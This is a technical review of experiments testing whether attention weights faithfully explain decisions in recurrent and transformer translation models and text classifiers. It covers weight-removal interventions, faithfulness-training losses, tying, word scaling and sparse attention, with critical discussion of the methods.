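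The result fits their prediction, but it doesn't show that the tasks need learned self-attention, because they changed the weights only at test time and errors from one shuffled layer feed into the next. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that mix words with a random matrix. The matrix was fixed before training and didn't depend on the input, and the rest of the network could adapt to it. On Yelp sentiment, this model reached 92.56%, compared with 90.55% for an ordinary transformer.

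The same design failed on a retrieval task. The input was a sequence of up to 30 pairs of symbols, followed by the first symbol of one pair, and the model had to supply its partner. The ordinary transformer got 100% right, and the random-mixing model got 11.24%. Dong and colleagues also tested a model that computes its attention weights from the input, using random parameters that are never trained. It scored 97.01%, so the attention weights had to depend on the input, but the parameters that compute them could stay random. Yelp sentiment and retrieval both use a single sequence, and self-attention is not a gate in either, but only in retrieval does the answer depend on finding one particular item.

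## Recurrent translation: removing the most attended source word

When Vashishth and colleagues replaced the learned attention weights with uniform ones at every step, their translation models nearly stopped working. This shows that the models need attention, but not whether the most heavily weighted source word explains a particular output word. Moradi and colleagues tested this by changing the weights for one output word at a time. When they removed the weight from the most attended source word, 52% of function words and 15% of content words in the output stayed the same. They concluded that attention weights by themselves cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. The results for function words give this conclusion some support, but those for content words mostly favour attention.

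### One output word at a time

The model is a two-layer LSTM encoder-decoder that translates German into English, trained and tested on the public IWSLT 2014 dataset. Its vocabulary has 50,000 words for each language. The attention layer scores source position i by s·W·hᵢ, where s is the decoder's state, hᵢ is the encoder's state at position i, and W is a learned matrix. *Training with Adversaries to Improve Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, 2020) gives the number of test sentences as 6,750. For these, the model outputs 139,465 tokens, or about 21 per sentence. Function words, which here include punctuation and the end-of-sentence token, make up 68% of the tokens.

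The decoder's state depends on the previous output word, the previous state and the previous context vector. The model first uses the current context vector when it calculates the probabilities for the current word. Changing the attention weights for one word therefore does not affect the decoder's current state or the translation so far. The altered word is not fed back into the decoder to produce later words.

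One German test sentence ends "für alle verfügbar machen" ("make accessible to everyone"). When the model writes "accessible", most of its attention is on "verfügbar", the German word for it. Moradi and colleagues removed all the weight from "verfügbar" and gave the largest weight to "alle" ("everyone"), and the model still wrote "accessible". Like Jain and Wallace, who studied classifiers, they argue that a decision should not have several contradictory justifications, so an attention heat map that can change this much without changing the output is not trustworthy.

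The model could still have produced "accessible" for at least two reasons. First, if the translation so far read "and we want to make this material", few English words are likely to come next, and "accessible" is one of them. Second, "alle" stands directly before "verfügbar", and half of the encoder reads the sentence from right to left, so the hidden state for "alle" can contain information about "verfügbar". In that case the model would still have used "verfügbar", but from a neighbouring position.

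### Which words stay the same

The table gives the percentage of output words that each intervention left unchanged. The last column is the average of the two groups, weighted by their shares of the output.

| Intervention at one step | Function words | Content words | All output words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight removed | 52 | 15 | 40 |
| Uniform weights | 53 | 11 | 40 |
| Permuted weights | 33 | 6 | 24 |
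| Unchanged under at least one of these three | 68 | 21 | 53 |
| All weights zero | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| All weight on the last source position | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| Only the largest weight kept | 71 | 83 | 75 |
| Largest weight kept, the others equalised | 86 | 86 | 86 |

Permuting the weights does more damage than making them uniform. Moradi and colleagues suggest that permuting usually moves the large weight to a random source word, which misleads the decoder, whereas uniform weights favour no word.

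The same team repeated the first four tests on newly trained models in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021). In the German-English model, 55% of function words and 19% of content words stayed the same after the largest attention weight was removed. In the Czech-English model, 54% and 17% did. The gap between function words and content words therefore appears in more than one training run and source language.

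The 2021 study also sorts the words by part of speech. In the German-English model, 87% of particles and 81% of punctuation marks survived at least one of the three interventions, compared with 65% of determiners, 53% of verbs, 37% of nouns and 16% of numerals. These figures don't quite fit the 24% for content words as a whole, since numerals are the only part of speech usually counted as content words that falls below it. Presumably the part-of-speech tags and the list of function words divide the vocabulary differently. The order still makes sense, because a reader who sees only the first half of an English sentence can often guess the next preposition but hardly ever a number.

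Moradi and colleagues also think the gap arises because function words depend more on the words already produced, and content words more on the source. The idea comes from *Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2016), which gives the example of "of" after "is fond". Tu and colleagues tested the two influences by scaling them down in a recurrent Chinese-English system. Weakening the source's influence produced shorter translations, which human judges found more fluent but less accurate. When they halved the influence of the words already produced, most translations ran on to the maximum length, with repetitions such as "the export of the export of the export of". These results support the idea that the source and the words already produced contribute differently to a translation, but Tu and colleagues didn't test function words and content words separately,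 as Moradi and colleagues did.

The results for individual words fit the explanation. The token "'t", which nearly always follows a word like "don" or "can", survived at least one intervention in 96% of cases, and "be" did in 91%. "The" survived in 82% of cases but "this" in only 42%, perhaps because "the" is the decoder's default determiner when the source doesn't indicate another. The content words that survived most often include "bit" (88%), "course" (87%) and "states" (73%), which English speakers mostly use in "a little bit", "of course" and "United States".

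### Words that survive by default

Setting all the weights to zero reveals a weakness in the measure. The only words that survived were commas. Nine per cent of the function words is about 8,500 tokens, and the original translations contain 8,582 commas, so nearly every comma must have survived. The decoder probably outputs a comma at almost every step when its context vector is zero, and so matches the original wherever the original has a comma. Moradi and colleagues instead infer that the decoder is very good at predicting commas without attention, but such a decoder should also predict "'t" after "don", and no "'t" survived. The zero vector in Serrano and Smith's classifiers similarly produced the same class for every document.

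The other percentages may also include accidental matches of this kind. A disturbed decoder that falls back on common words will often write "the" where the original model also wrote "the", but it will rarely produce the right noun by chance. Word frequency alone could therefore explain some of the gap between function and content words. Measuring how much would require counting how often the altered model writes "the" where the original wrote something else, but Moradi and colleagues report only the matches.

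### The end-of-sentence token

In 94% of cases, the model still produced the end-of-sentence token under at least one of the three interventions. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention is a highly unreliable explanation of why the model stops. They warn engineers not to consult it when a translation ends too early and leaves part of the source untranslated.

Their explanation relies on *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (Shi, Knight and Yuret, 2016), which found that some units in a translation network track length. In a small network that copied strings of letters, one unit's value fell with each letter the encoder read and rose with each letter the decoder wrote. When the value returned to zero, the decoder stopped. In a full English-French system, no single unit fully tracked length, but the 1,000 units of a layer together predicted the number of words read so far almost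 perfectly. Moradi and colleagues propose that such units, rather than attention, determine when their decoder stops.

However, the network that Shi and colleagues studied had no attention, so its decoder had to carry any information about length in its own state, whereas a model with attention can look at the source again at every step. Shi and colleagues also say that the two units they followed through a translation "do not form a simple switch". If the decoder's state were enough, some end-of-sentence tokens should also have survived when all the weights were zero, but none did. This last objection is not decisive, because a context vector of zeros may overwhelm whatever signal the state contains.

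A simpler explanation is that the end-of-sentence token nearly always follows a full stop, so it is easy to predict once the decoder has written the full stop. The translations contain 6,748 end-of-sentence tokens and 6,526 full stops, and most of the remaining sentences presumably end in a question mark. Moradi and colleagues report that the full stop itself survived in only 60% of cases, compared with 85% for commas. The decoder seems to determine where the sentence ends when it writes the full stop, and that step depends more on attention than writing the end-of-sentence token does.

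With all the attention weight on the last source position, 98% of full stops and 99% of end-of-sentence tokens were unchanged, but only 2% of content words were. The last position usually holds the source sentence's final punctuation, so attending to it could help the model predict the end of the sentence.

Transformers show a similar pattern. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much the source and the words already produced each contribute to an output word, as shares that add up to 1. In an English-French transformer, the source's share declined gradually as the translation grew, then dropped sharply for the end-of-sentence token. The remaining share was spread widely over the source words. If recurrent models behave the same way, no single source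 word explains the end-of-sentence token, and a heat map that highlights one would be misleading.

The evidence doesn't fully support the warning about translations that stop too early. Nearly all the 6,748 tokens end a sentence after its full stop, where stopping is easy to predict. A premature end may come in the middle of a clause, and Moradi and colleagues don't report those cases separately.

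### Removing the top weight and keeping only that weight

The conclusion that attention is unreliable is based on the first four rows of the table, and mainly on the function words. Removing the largest weight changed 85% of content words, and 79% changed under all three interventions. Keeping only the largest weight left 83% unchanged. The most attended position therefore usually holds enough information to produce the word, while the other positions together usually don't. In Serrano and Smith's classifiers, by contrast, removing the top position typically didn't change the decision because other positions held the same evidence.

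Part of this contrast follows from the removal formula. Removing the hidden state with the largest weight α moves the context vector by α times the distance between that state and the average of the others, while keeping only that state moves it by (1 − α) times the same distance. Removal therefore moves the vector farther whenever α is above 0.5, and four times as far when α is 0.8.

Two rows of the table avoid this problem because both put all the weight on a single position. Putting it on the position with the most attention preserved 83% of content words and 71% of function words, while putting it on the last position in the sentence preserved 2% and 20%. Full stops and end-of-sentence tokens account for about two thirds of that 20%. The last position is unusual, so a randomly chosen word would have been a better comparison, but permuting the weights comes close to that and preserves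 only 6% of content words. These differences are far too large to arise if attention pointed to arbitrary positions.

The smaller weights matter too, mostly for function words. Adding the other positions back with equal weights raised the share of function words that stayed unchanged from 71% to 86%, but raised the share for content words only from 83% to 86%. Moradi and colleagues take this to mean that generating a function word requires some general representation of the source sentence, and that precise weights on the less attended positions may be unnecessary. The pale shades in an attention heat map are therefore less informative than the darkest one, though equalising the smaller weights still changed about one word in seven.

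Moradi and colleagues correctly describe their percentages as lower bounds, because untried weights might preserve more words. But a search over some 20 weights would often find a combination that keeps one word on top, for the reason that Wiegreffe and Pinter gave about classifiers, so a high success rate would be weak evidence about how the model normally chooses its words. By 2021 the team had adopted a milder view, writing that attention in translation is clearly useful and "by and large it must be faithful", and treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

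The largest weight may mark the right hidden state without marking the right word. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) found that attention often goes to context words that influence the translation as well as to the word that the model is translating. Tang and Nivre, whose study Moradi summarises in the thesis, looked at nouns with several meanings. Attention stayed mostly on the noun, and the encoder had already used the surrounding words to work out its meaning. A heat map would show which noun the model translated but not which surrounding words influenced the translation.

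### The missing control and the missing probabilities

Moradi and colleagues did not run a control to measure how many words change when a random weight is removed. Such a removal would probably change few content words, because equalising every weight except the largest left 86% of them unchanged, and removing one small weight usually disturbs the context vector less than equalising does.

The distribution of the weights also suggests that the control would be easy to pass. The 2021 study reports an average entropy of 0.89 for its German-English model, a spread equivalent to an even split over about 2.4 positions. The largest weight must therefore average at least e^(−0.89), or 0.41. In a 20-word sentence, the other 19 weights would then average no more than about 0.03. As in the flat classifiers, removing one of those at random would seldom change the output much. Vashishth and colleagues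 did run the random-weight control on translation, and removing the largest weight had a substantially greater effect than removing a random one.

A more serious gap is that the experiment records only whether the most probable word changed. If the probability of "the" fell from 0.95 to 0.30 and no other word rose above 0.20, the word would count as unchanged. But if "accessible" had a probability of 0.41 and "available" 0.39, moving little more than 0.01 from the first to the second would count as a change. Serrano and Smith warned about this coarseness.

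The two errors probably affect the two groups of words differently. Content words tend to have more near-synonyms, so the count may exaggerate how much they depend on the attended position. The count may also understate the dependence of function words, because where grammar leaves the decoder little choice, a function word can lose much of its probability and remain the most probable word. The true gap between the groups could therefore be narrower than 52% against 15%. Total variation distance would have shown whether it is, with little extra computation, since the model computes the whole output distribution anyway. The team later used the probability of the original word when it trained models to depend more on attention.

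### Why one altered step does so much less than many

Using uniform attention weights at a single step leaves about 40% of the words unchanged. When Vashishth and colleagues used them at every step, their BLEU score on image captions fell from 31.3 to 1.9. The two experiments use different models and data, but their results are compatible, and much of the difference comes from how BLEU works.

Imagine piecing together a translation from the one-step results, and suppose that each word survives with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A sequence of four words then survives intact only 0.4⁴ of the time, or 2.6%. Measured against the model's own original translation, and counting no accidental matches, the BLEU score would be

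100 × (0.4 × 0.4² × 0.4³ × 0.4⁴)^(1/4) ≈ 10

This is a loss of about 90% before any error has affected a later word. The surviving words probably cluster, which would raise the score somewhat. But they would be mostly function words, so the patched translation would lose nearly all its meaning.

When the weights stay uniform throughout the translation, the decoder also receives its own wrong words as input, and its state takes in one uninformative context vector after another. According to Tu and colleagues, the state normally records which parts of the source the model has already translated, because it receives a different context vector at each step. Uniform weights make all these vectors the same, so they carry no information about how far the translation has got.

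A wrong opening can also make a decoder rely less on the source. Voita and colleagues replaced the start of their transformer's translation with the start of an unrelated sentence. Even when this opening was a single token long, the source's relative contribution to the predictions dropped considerably at every later position. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes a related failure in transformers that receive fixed guidance about where to attend. Once the model's translation departs from the expected one, the guidance no longer matches the words it is generating and prevents it from correcting itself.

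One-step tests avoid these problems, so they are better for examining a single heat map. But they also understate how much the model depends on attention. The decoder may still produce "States" after its source word is removed because it has just written "united", and it probably wrote "united" because an earlier attention distribution put weight on the German name. The test counts "united" as information the decoder has without attention, although attention supplied it one step earlier.

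## Training models to respond when attention is removed

The 2019 recurrent translation model often produced the same word after losing its most attended source position. To change this, Moradi and colleagues added a term to the training loss in 2021 that rewards a model for changing its output when its attention weights change, and the share of words that changed rose sharply. It is harder to tell whether the weights became more faithful, because the training used the same interventions as the test. Several studies of classifiers avoid this problem by changing the training in other ways and using the interventions only for testing.

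### The score

Moradi and colleagues define the faithfulness of a model's attention as

F = (output words that change under every chosen intervention) / (all output words)

The experimenters zero the largest weight, make the weights uniform, or permute them so that the largest weight moves. The score is one minus the survival rate, which is given above for the 2019 model. The permutation test is lenient because the experimenters can shuffle the weights several times, stopping as soon as the word changes.

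Under all three interventions together, a normally trained German-English model scores 76% on content words but only about 46% overall, because most of its output is function words.

The score doesn't penalize oversensitivity. A model that changed its output word after any disturbance, however slight, would score 100%, although its attention weights would explain nothing. A control that removes randomly chosen weights would expose such a model, because its word would change even when the removed weight was small. This matters little for a normally trained model, because normal training doesn't reward oversensitivity, but it matters a good deal when a model is trained to raise the score.

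### The added loss

Training adjusts parameters in small steps and needs a loss that responds to small steps. A count of changed words doesn't, so Moradi and colleagues use probabilities instead. Let y be the correct word in the reference translation and ŷ the word the model prefers with its own attention weights. The loss for one output word is then

L = −ln p(y) + 0.5 ln p₁(ŷ) + 0.375 ln p₂(ŷ) + 0.125 ln p₃(ŷ)

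The first term is the ordinary translation loss. In the other terms, p₁ is the model's probability after the largest attention weight is removed, p₂ is its probability with uniform weights, and p₃ is its probability with permuted weights. Training lowers L, so it raises the original word's probability when attention is intact and lowers it when attention is altered in these ways.

Suppose the model correctly gives "the" a probability of 0.95, and each intervention reduces this only to 0.60. Raising the 0.95 to 1 would lower the loss by 0.05. Reducing the 0.60 to 0.08 would lower it by about 2.0, so nearly all the possible improvement comes from changing how the decoder responds to altered attention. The new terms have little effect on a content word whose probability already collapses under the interventions.

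Without a limit, the model could keep lowering the loss by pushing these probabilities closer to zero, making its translations worse. Moradi and colleagues therefore cap the size of the added loss at 2.5 per output word. Since e^(−2.5) is about 0.08, the added loss stops falling once the original word's probability drops to roughly 8%, when another word is nearly always more probable.

Training with this loss from the start worked poorly. The model had trouble learning to lower a word's probability under intervention before it had learned to give correct words a reasonable probability, so Moradi and colleagues first trained each model normally, then fine-tuned it with the new loss. They chose the saved version of each model with the highest score among those within 0.5 BLEU of the best on validation data.

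### What changed

The table gives the scores as content words / function words. The first four columns of figures are for Czech-English.

| Training | Largest weight removed | Uniform | Permuted | All three | All three, German-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83 / 46 | 90 / 48 | 94 / 64 | 78 / 33 | 76 / 32 |
| Against removal | 91 / 84 | 93 / 87 | 98 / 95 | 86 / 74 | 87 / 82 |
| Against uniform weights | 84 / 56 | 98 / 98 | 97 / 91 | 83 / 54 | 80 / 58 |
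| Against permuted weights | 86 / 74 | 95 / 97 | 96 / 98 | 83 / 71 | 82 / 72 |
| Against all three | 91 / 83 | 99 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 89 / 82 | 89 / 86 |
| With an entropy penalty | 78 / 46 | 90 / 48 | 94 / 64 | 73 / 33 | 76 / 33 |

With the full loss, the score for function words rises from 33% to 82% in Czech-English and from 32% to 86% in German-English. Content words start higher and reach 89% in both language pairs.

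The gains also differ by part of speech. In German-English, punctuation rises from 19% to 70% and particles from 13% to 63%, while numerals rise only from 84% to 86%. No part of speech exceeds 87% and most are well below it, so these figures can't average to the 86% and 89% in the table. They probably come from a different saved version of the model, but they still clearly show an increase.

Translation quality didn't drop. Averaged over three training runs, BLEU rose from 19.68 to 20.4 in Czech-English and from 24.85 to 25.21 in German-English. The normally trained models received extra training steps to make the comparison fair. These runs are separate from the models in the table, so the model with the best BLEU may not be the one with the best scores.

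Moradi and colleagues suggest that the new loss makes the decoder rely less on the words it has already produced. One German sentence begins "es ist alles hier" ("it's all here"). The normal model produced "it's all right", a common English phrase, while the retrained one produced "it's all here". In another sentence, the normal model translated "im Norden" ("in the north") as "north america". Altering the attention did not change the normal model's output in these examples. They are hand-picked, but they show the kind of error a decoder makes when it favors common phrases over the source text.

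The last row of the table tests the simpler idea that sharper attention is more faithful. A penalty on the entropy of the weights cut the average entropy in the Czech-English model from 0.69 to 0.35, equivalent to going from an even split over 2.0 positions to one over 1.4. By the removal formula, losing a larger weight should shift the context vector further, yet the function-word score stayed at 33% and the content-word score fell from 78% to 73%. The decoder evidently produced most function words without responding to the shift. Training against the interventions instead spread the weights slightly, to an entropy of 0.84, while the score rose. Moradi presented the other main results at a workshop in December 2020 but left this comparison out.

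### Does a higher score mean truer weights?

A model trained on a test may learn to pass it in a way that defeats the test's purpose. The training is meant to make the decoder depend more on the attended position, which would make the heat map more accurate because the model has changed to fit it. But the decoder could instead learn to detect context vectors that look tampered with and output a different word when it finds one. It could then pass every test while relying on the attended position no more than before.

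After training against uniform weights alone, 98% of the function words in Czech-English changed under uniform weights, but 44% stayed the same when the largest weight was removed. In German-English, the figures were 100% and 40%. If the training had mainly tied each word to its most attended position, removing the largest weight should have changed many more words. At least part of what these models learned seems specific to uniform weights, which would be easy to recognise because they give the decoder the same average at every step of a sentence.

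The other models trained on a single intervention gave more encouraging results. Training against removal raised the function-word score under uniform weights from 48% to 87%, and training against permuted weights raised the score under removal from 46% to 74%. Moradi and colleagues infer that each kind of training strengthens the decoder's dependence on attention in general. This is the study's best evidence that the models learned more than how to pass the test they were trained on, but it isn't conclusive. All three interventions reduce the weight on the same position, and a decoder that had become sensitive to any unusual context vector would produce the same pattern.

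Keeping only the largest attention weight would show whether the retrained decoder depends more on the most attended position or has become sensitive to anything unusual. Most of the 2019 model's output words stayed the same under this change. In the retrained model, that share should hold steady or rise under the first explanation and fall under the second. Removing a random small weight would be informative for the same reason. Moradi and colleagues report neither test, and nothing in their loss rewards a model for keeping the same output word when the change should be harmless.

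The BLEU results slightly support the intended explanation. BLEU is computed with the attention weights untouched, so a model can't raise its score by recognising tampering. But a gain of 0.4 to 0.7 could come from almost any constraint that reduces overfitting, which is one of the explanations Moradi and colleagues give. They regard greater faithfulness as necessary but not sufficient for people to interpret a model, and they don't claim that the new heat maps are easier to understand.

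### Should "the" depend on a source word?

A low score for function words may accurately describe the model and need no correction. When grammar allows only one next word, the translation so far explains that word. Czech has no articles, so an English "the" often has no Czech counterpart. Training nevertheless raised the score for determiners in Czech-English from 38% to 70%. The decoder must now get a signal from some source position that it did not need before, and a heat map highlighting that position is harder to interpret than one for a noun.

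The loss also penalises a decoder for writing the only grammatical word when its attention is altered. To reduce this penalty, the decoder has to prefer a worse word. This does no harm while attention works normally, but it may remove a useful fallback when attention goes wrong without being altered. Moradi and colleagues say they didn't study robustness.

They reply that anyone who doesn't want function words to depend on attention can leave those words out of the added loss. They prefer to include them because attention may help the decoder with function words that depend on distant parts of the sentence, and so improve the translation. The higher BLEU is consistent with this, but training a model with the added loss on content words only would have tested it directly.

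Multi-word expressions raise a similar difficulty. In the study's opening example, a Czech-English model translates "sto let" ("a hundred years") as "century" while attending to "sto". The model still outputs "century" when it gives "sto" no attention, which Moradi and colleagues call unfaithful. But "let" is half of the phrase, and its hidden state almost certainly contains information about "sto". A model that stopped producing "century" when attention moved to "let" would score higher on faithfulness without making better use of the source.

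### Classifiers that keep words in their places

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, did not use the interventions in training. They worked with the same kind of LSTM classifier as Jain and Wallace, and attributed the weak link between attention and words to the task. A classifier is trained only to predict the right label, so its encoder can discard information about an individual word and fill that word's hidden state with information from elsewhere in the text.

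Their first remedy, tying, adds a penalty proportional to

(1/T) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − eᵢ‖²

where eᵢ is the vector of word i before the encoder has processed it. The penalty keeps each hidden state close to its own word. The second remedy hides 15% of the words at random and trains the encoder to predict them as well as the label, which also requires it to retain information about words.

The table gives results for additive attention, in the order normal / tied / word prediction. The last column is the probability the output layer assigns to the predicted class when given a single hidden state, averaged over positions.

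| Dataset | F1 | F1 lost, uniform weights | F1 lost, permuted weights | Mean probability from one position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 / 83.5 / 82.8 | 2.8 / 7.0 / 5.9 | 5.0 / 18.0 / 15.6 | 0.712 / 0.586 / 0.630 |
| AG News | 95.9 / 95.0 / 95.2 | 2.3 / 3.3 / 1.5 | 3.9 / 14.6 / 6.6 | 0.887 / 0.615 / 0.695 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 / 91.4 / 91.5 | 9.8 / 39.7 / 76.3 | 14.1 / 43.2 / 66.0 | 0.811 / 0.577 / 0.514 |
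| IMDB | 88.3 / 87.1 / 87.5 | 10.0 / 56.2 / 22.8 | 13.4 / 43.3 / 26.5 | 0.625 / 0.533 / 0.562 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 / 91.3 / 89.7 | 21.6 / 31.4 / 35.0 | 22.4 / 27.6 / 37.7 | 0.568 / 0.531 / 0.515 |

Both remedies make the predictions depend far more on the learned weights, and they lower F1 by at most 2.7 points. The models were never trained with uniform or permuted weights, so they can't have learned to recognise them. The result is therefore stronger evidence than a high score from a model trained on the test.

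The last column helps explain the change. Because the output layer is linear, the margin of a text is the weighted average of the margins of its positions, as in the three-position example above. In the normal AG News model, an average hidden state alone gives the predicted class a probability of 0.887, so almost any set of weights gives the same prediction. Tying lowers this probability to 0.615. Most words are then near the boundary between the classes, and the prediction depends on whether the few words farther from it receive large weights.

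The size of the drops is less informative than it looks because F1 here measures success on the positive class only. With balanced classes, a model that labels every text positive scores 67 and one that labels every text negative scores 0, though both are equally uninformative. One tied anaemia model, with dot-product attention, drops from 91.0 to 0 under uniform weights because it no longer identifies any positive cases. Some of the variation between datasets may reflect which class a model defaults to when its attention weights are changed.

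Tutek and Šnajder also tried encoders with more layers. The normal models became less sensitive to the attention weights, and on IMDB the loss under uniform weights shrank from 10.0 points with one layer to 1.2 with three. The effect of tying usually shrank too, and in the same comparison it fell from 56.2 points to 7.6. Tutek and Šnajder call these results preliminary and describe their remedies as a whole as "by no means foolproof", and a single bad explanation could do harm where people use it to make decisions.

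### A second score for every word

Chrysostomou and Aletras give the classifier a source of information that no context can reach. For every word in the vocabulary, the model learns a score sᵢ that is the same wherever the word occurs, and the context vector becomes

c = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ hᵢ

In the simplest version, the model learns one number per word, multiplies the word's vector by that number and sums the components to get sᵢ. The idea comes from bag-of-words classifiers, which give each word a fixed weight and are easy to inspect. Across five datasets and five encoders, the F1 scores stay about the same.

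The table compares models without and with this scaling when the experimenters delete words from the input.

| Encoder | Flips from deleting the top word, by attention | By gradient times attention | Fraction deleted before a flip, by attention | By gradient times attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8% → 6.2% | 5.7% → 8.0% | 0.59 → 0.46 | 0.52 → 0.29 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 6.2% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 12.8% | 0.56 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.20 |
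| Recurrent (GRU) | 6.2% → 5.7% | 8.3% → 14.2% | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.43 → 0.16 |
| Convolutional | 9.3% → 6.2% | 13.9% → 14.7% | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.27 → 0.16 |
| Perceptron | 8.0% → 6.0% | 13.7% → 14.6% | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.17 → 0.15 |

After this training, ranking by gradient times attention improves everywhere, and by a large margin for the recurrent encoders. In the hospital records, the number of deletions this ranking needs to change the diagnosis falls from about 220 to 44. But ranking by attention weight alone becomes worse at finding the single most important word in every encoder except BERT.

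This may be because the coefficient on hᵢ in the formula for c is now αᵢsᵢ. A heat map of αᵢ leaves out sᵢ, which can be large, small or negative. The gradient with respect to αᵢ includes sᵢ as a factor, so rankings that use the gradient account for it. Scaling therefore does little for the ordinary attention heat map, and its benefit depends on using another quantity instead.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also compare their best ranking with three methods that don't use attention, including integrated gradients, and find that it needs fewer deletions to change a model's decision in 40 of 50 cases. However, they test their ranking on scaled models and the other methods on unscaled ones. Scaling mostly helped the other three methods too, which suggests that the decisions of scaled models are easier to change whichever method is used. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the scaled models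 than for attention as a way of explaining them.

### Sparse attention

Sparsemax is a replacement for softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. It chooses the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the raw scores in squared distance. Softmax turns the scores 1.79, 1.10 and 0 into weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while sparsemax gives about 0.85, 0.15 and 0. This makes a heat map of the weights cleaner, and engineers have often promoted such functions as more interpretable.

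*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested this on IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups. It compared the attention weights in LSTM models with gradient measures of importance for the hidden states and for the words. For hidden states, sparsemax raised the rank correlation from about 0.78 to 0.98. This is largely automatic, since a hidden state with zero weight can't affect the output and so also has zero gradient. For words, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.31 on IMDB, barely changed on 20 Newsgroups (0.24 to 0.25) and rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on SST. In small transformers, it fell on all three datasets, most on IMDB, from 0.67 to 0.44.

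Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the words of a text influence each hidden state, on a scale from 0 (one word only) to 1 (all words equally). The averages for LSTMs were between 0.68 and 0.93 with both sparse and ordinary attention. So even when sparse weights pick out only a few hidden states, each of those states still draws on much of the text.

Meister and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume sparse attention is more interpretable without further evidence, and that it may even be less interpretable. The first claim is well supported and agrees with the failed entropy penalty in translation. The second is weaker because it depends mainly on IMDB and the transformers, and one supporting argument seems to have the wrong sign. They write that importance spreads over more words as attention gets sparser, but the correlations they print are negative (between −0.41 and −0.94),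 which means the reverse by their own definition of the sparsity setting. They also acknowledge that Treviso and Martins found sparsity helpful for explaining decisions, and Neely and Schouten's higher correlations among words with non-zero weights also suggest that sparsity helps.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Removing most of the attention weights in every layer of a transformer limits how much the words mix, because attention is the only route by which information passes between them. The case for sparsity is different with a recurrent encoder, which mixes words before attention begins, so sparse attention can't undo the mixing.

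In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained two language models, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, to work with most of their attention connections removed. They multiplied each attention weight by a learned switch that is either 0 or 1, and trained the model to set as many switches as possible to 0 while keeping its prediction loss near the original. In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the connections between tokens remained, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo, 0.44% remained, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

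Draye and colleagues train a model to work without most of its attention connections, whereas Moradi and colleagues train one to fail without its largest weights. After Draye and colleagues' training, a blank area in the heat map reliably means that no information passed there. They then looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the parallel attention units within each layer) that accounted for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer in a copying task. This set contained 9 heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original. The smaller set describes the retrained model, though, and the original may well have solved the task differently. Draye and colleagues warn that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations". The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need for fine-tuning as the method's main limitation.

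In similar research on images, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, add a loss term that rewards a vision model when its heat map falls inside the object's outline and penalises it when the map falls outside. They report that the highlighted regions influence the decision over 35% more than with recent alternatives. Their heat maps come from gradients, not attention weights, so the result doesn't transfer directly to attention, but it shows that training towards regions chosen by people can also increase how much the highlighted regions influence the output.

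*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) uses a stricter design. One network selects regions of the image, and a second makes the prediction from those regions alone. The image is masked before the second network processes it, so that network can't mix content from the rest of the image into its representations of the selected regions. But the first network takes the whole image as input, so its choice of regions could carry information about what lies outside them.

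In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) improve the explanation without changing the language model. They remove parts of the input and use the resulting changes in output to learn how much each head's attention weights should count towards a token's importance. The estimates are about as reliable as those from methods that need many removals for every new text, and take far less computation. Averaging the weights over all heads is less reliable, which suggests that the weights contain useful information about influence but that removal experiments are needed to learn how to use it.

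## Transformer translation: many heads, many layers

A recurrent translation model computes one set of attention weights over the source sentence for each output word. The standard transformer computes 48, because each of its six decoder layers has eight attention heads. An experimenter who wants to zero the largest weight must therefore pick a head or a layer, or combine them, and the choice can change which source word has the largest weight. Much of the early evidence also tests whether the weights agree with word alignments made by people. This is a different question from faithfulness, because a model can attend to the right word without using it, or use a word that no annotator would have linked to the output.

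### Which weight is the largest?

The decoder of a translation transformer takes in the source sentence through cross-attention. Every head has its own weights and its own learned matrices, which turn each encoder vector xⱼ into a value vector and then project it to the size of the decoder's state. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, treat the two steps as one function fʰ and write the output of a whole layer at output position i as

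yᵢ = Σⱼ Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ), where fʰ(x) = (xVʰ + bʰ)Oʰ

Here j runs over source positions and h over heads, αʰᵢⱼ is the attention weight, Vʰ and Oʰ are head h's matrices, and bʰ is a constant vector. Source word j contributes the inner sum, in which each head's weight multiplies a different vector.

Most studies average the weights over heads, which ignores the vectors that the weights multiply. Suppose one head gives three source words weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so a heat map would highlight the second word, although neither head gives it the largest weight. If the second head's vectors are ten times as long as the first's and all the vectors point roughly the same way, the third word contributes most to the layer's output.

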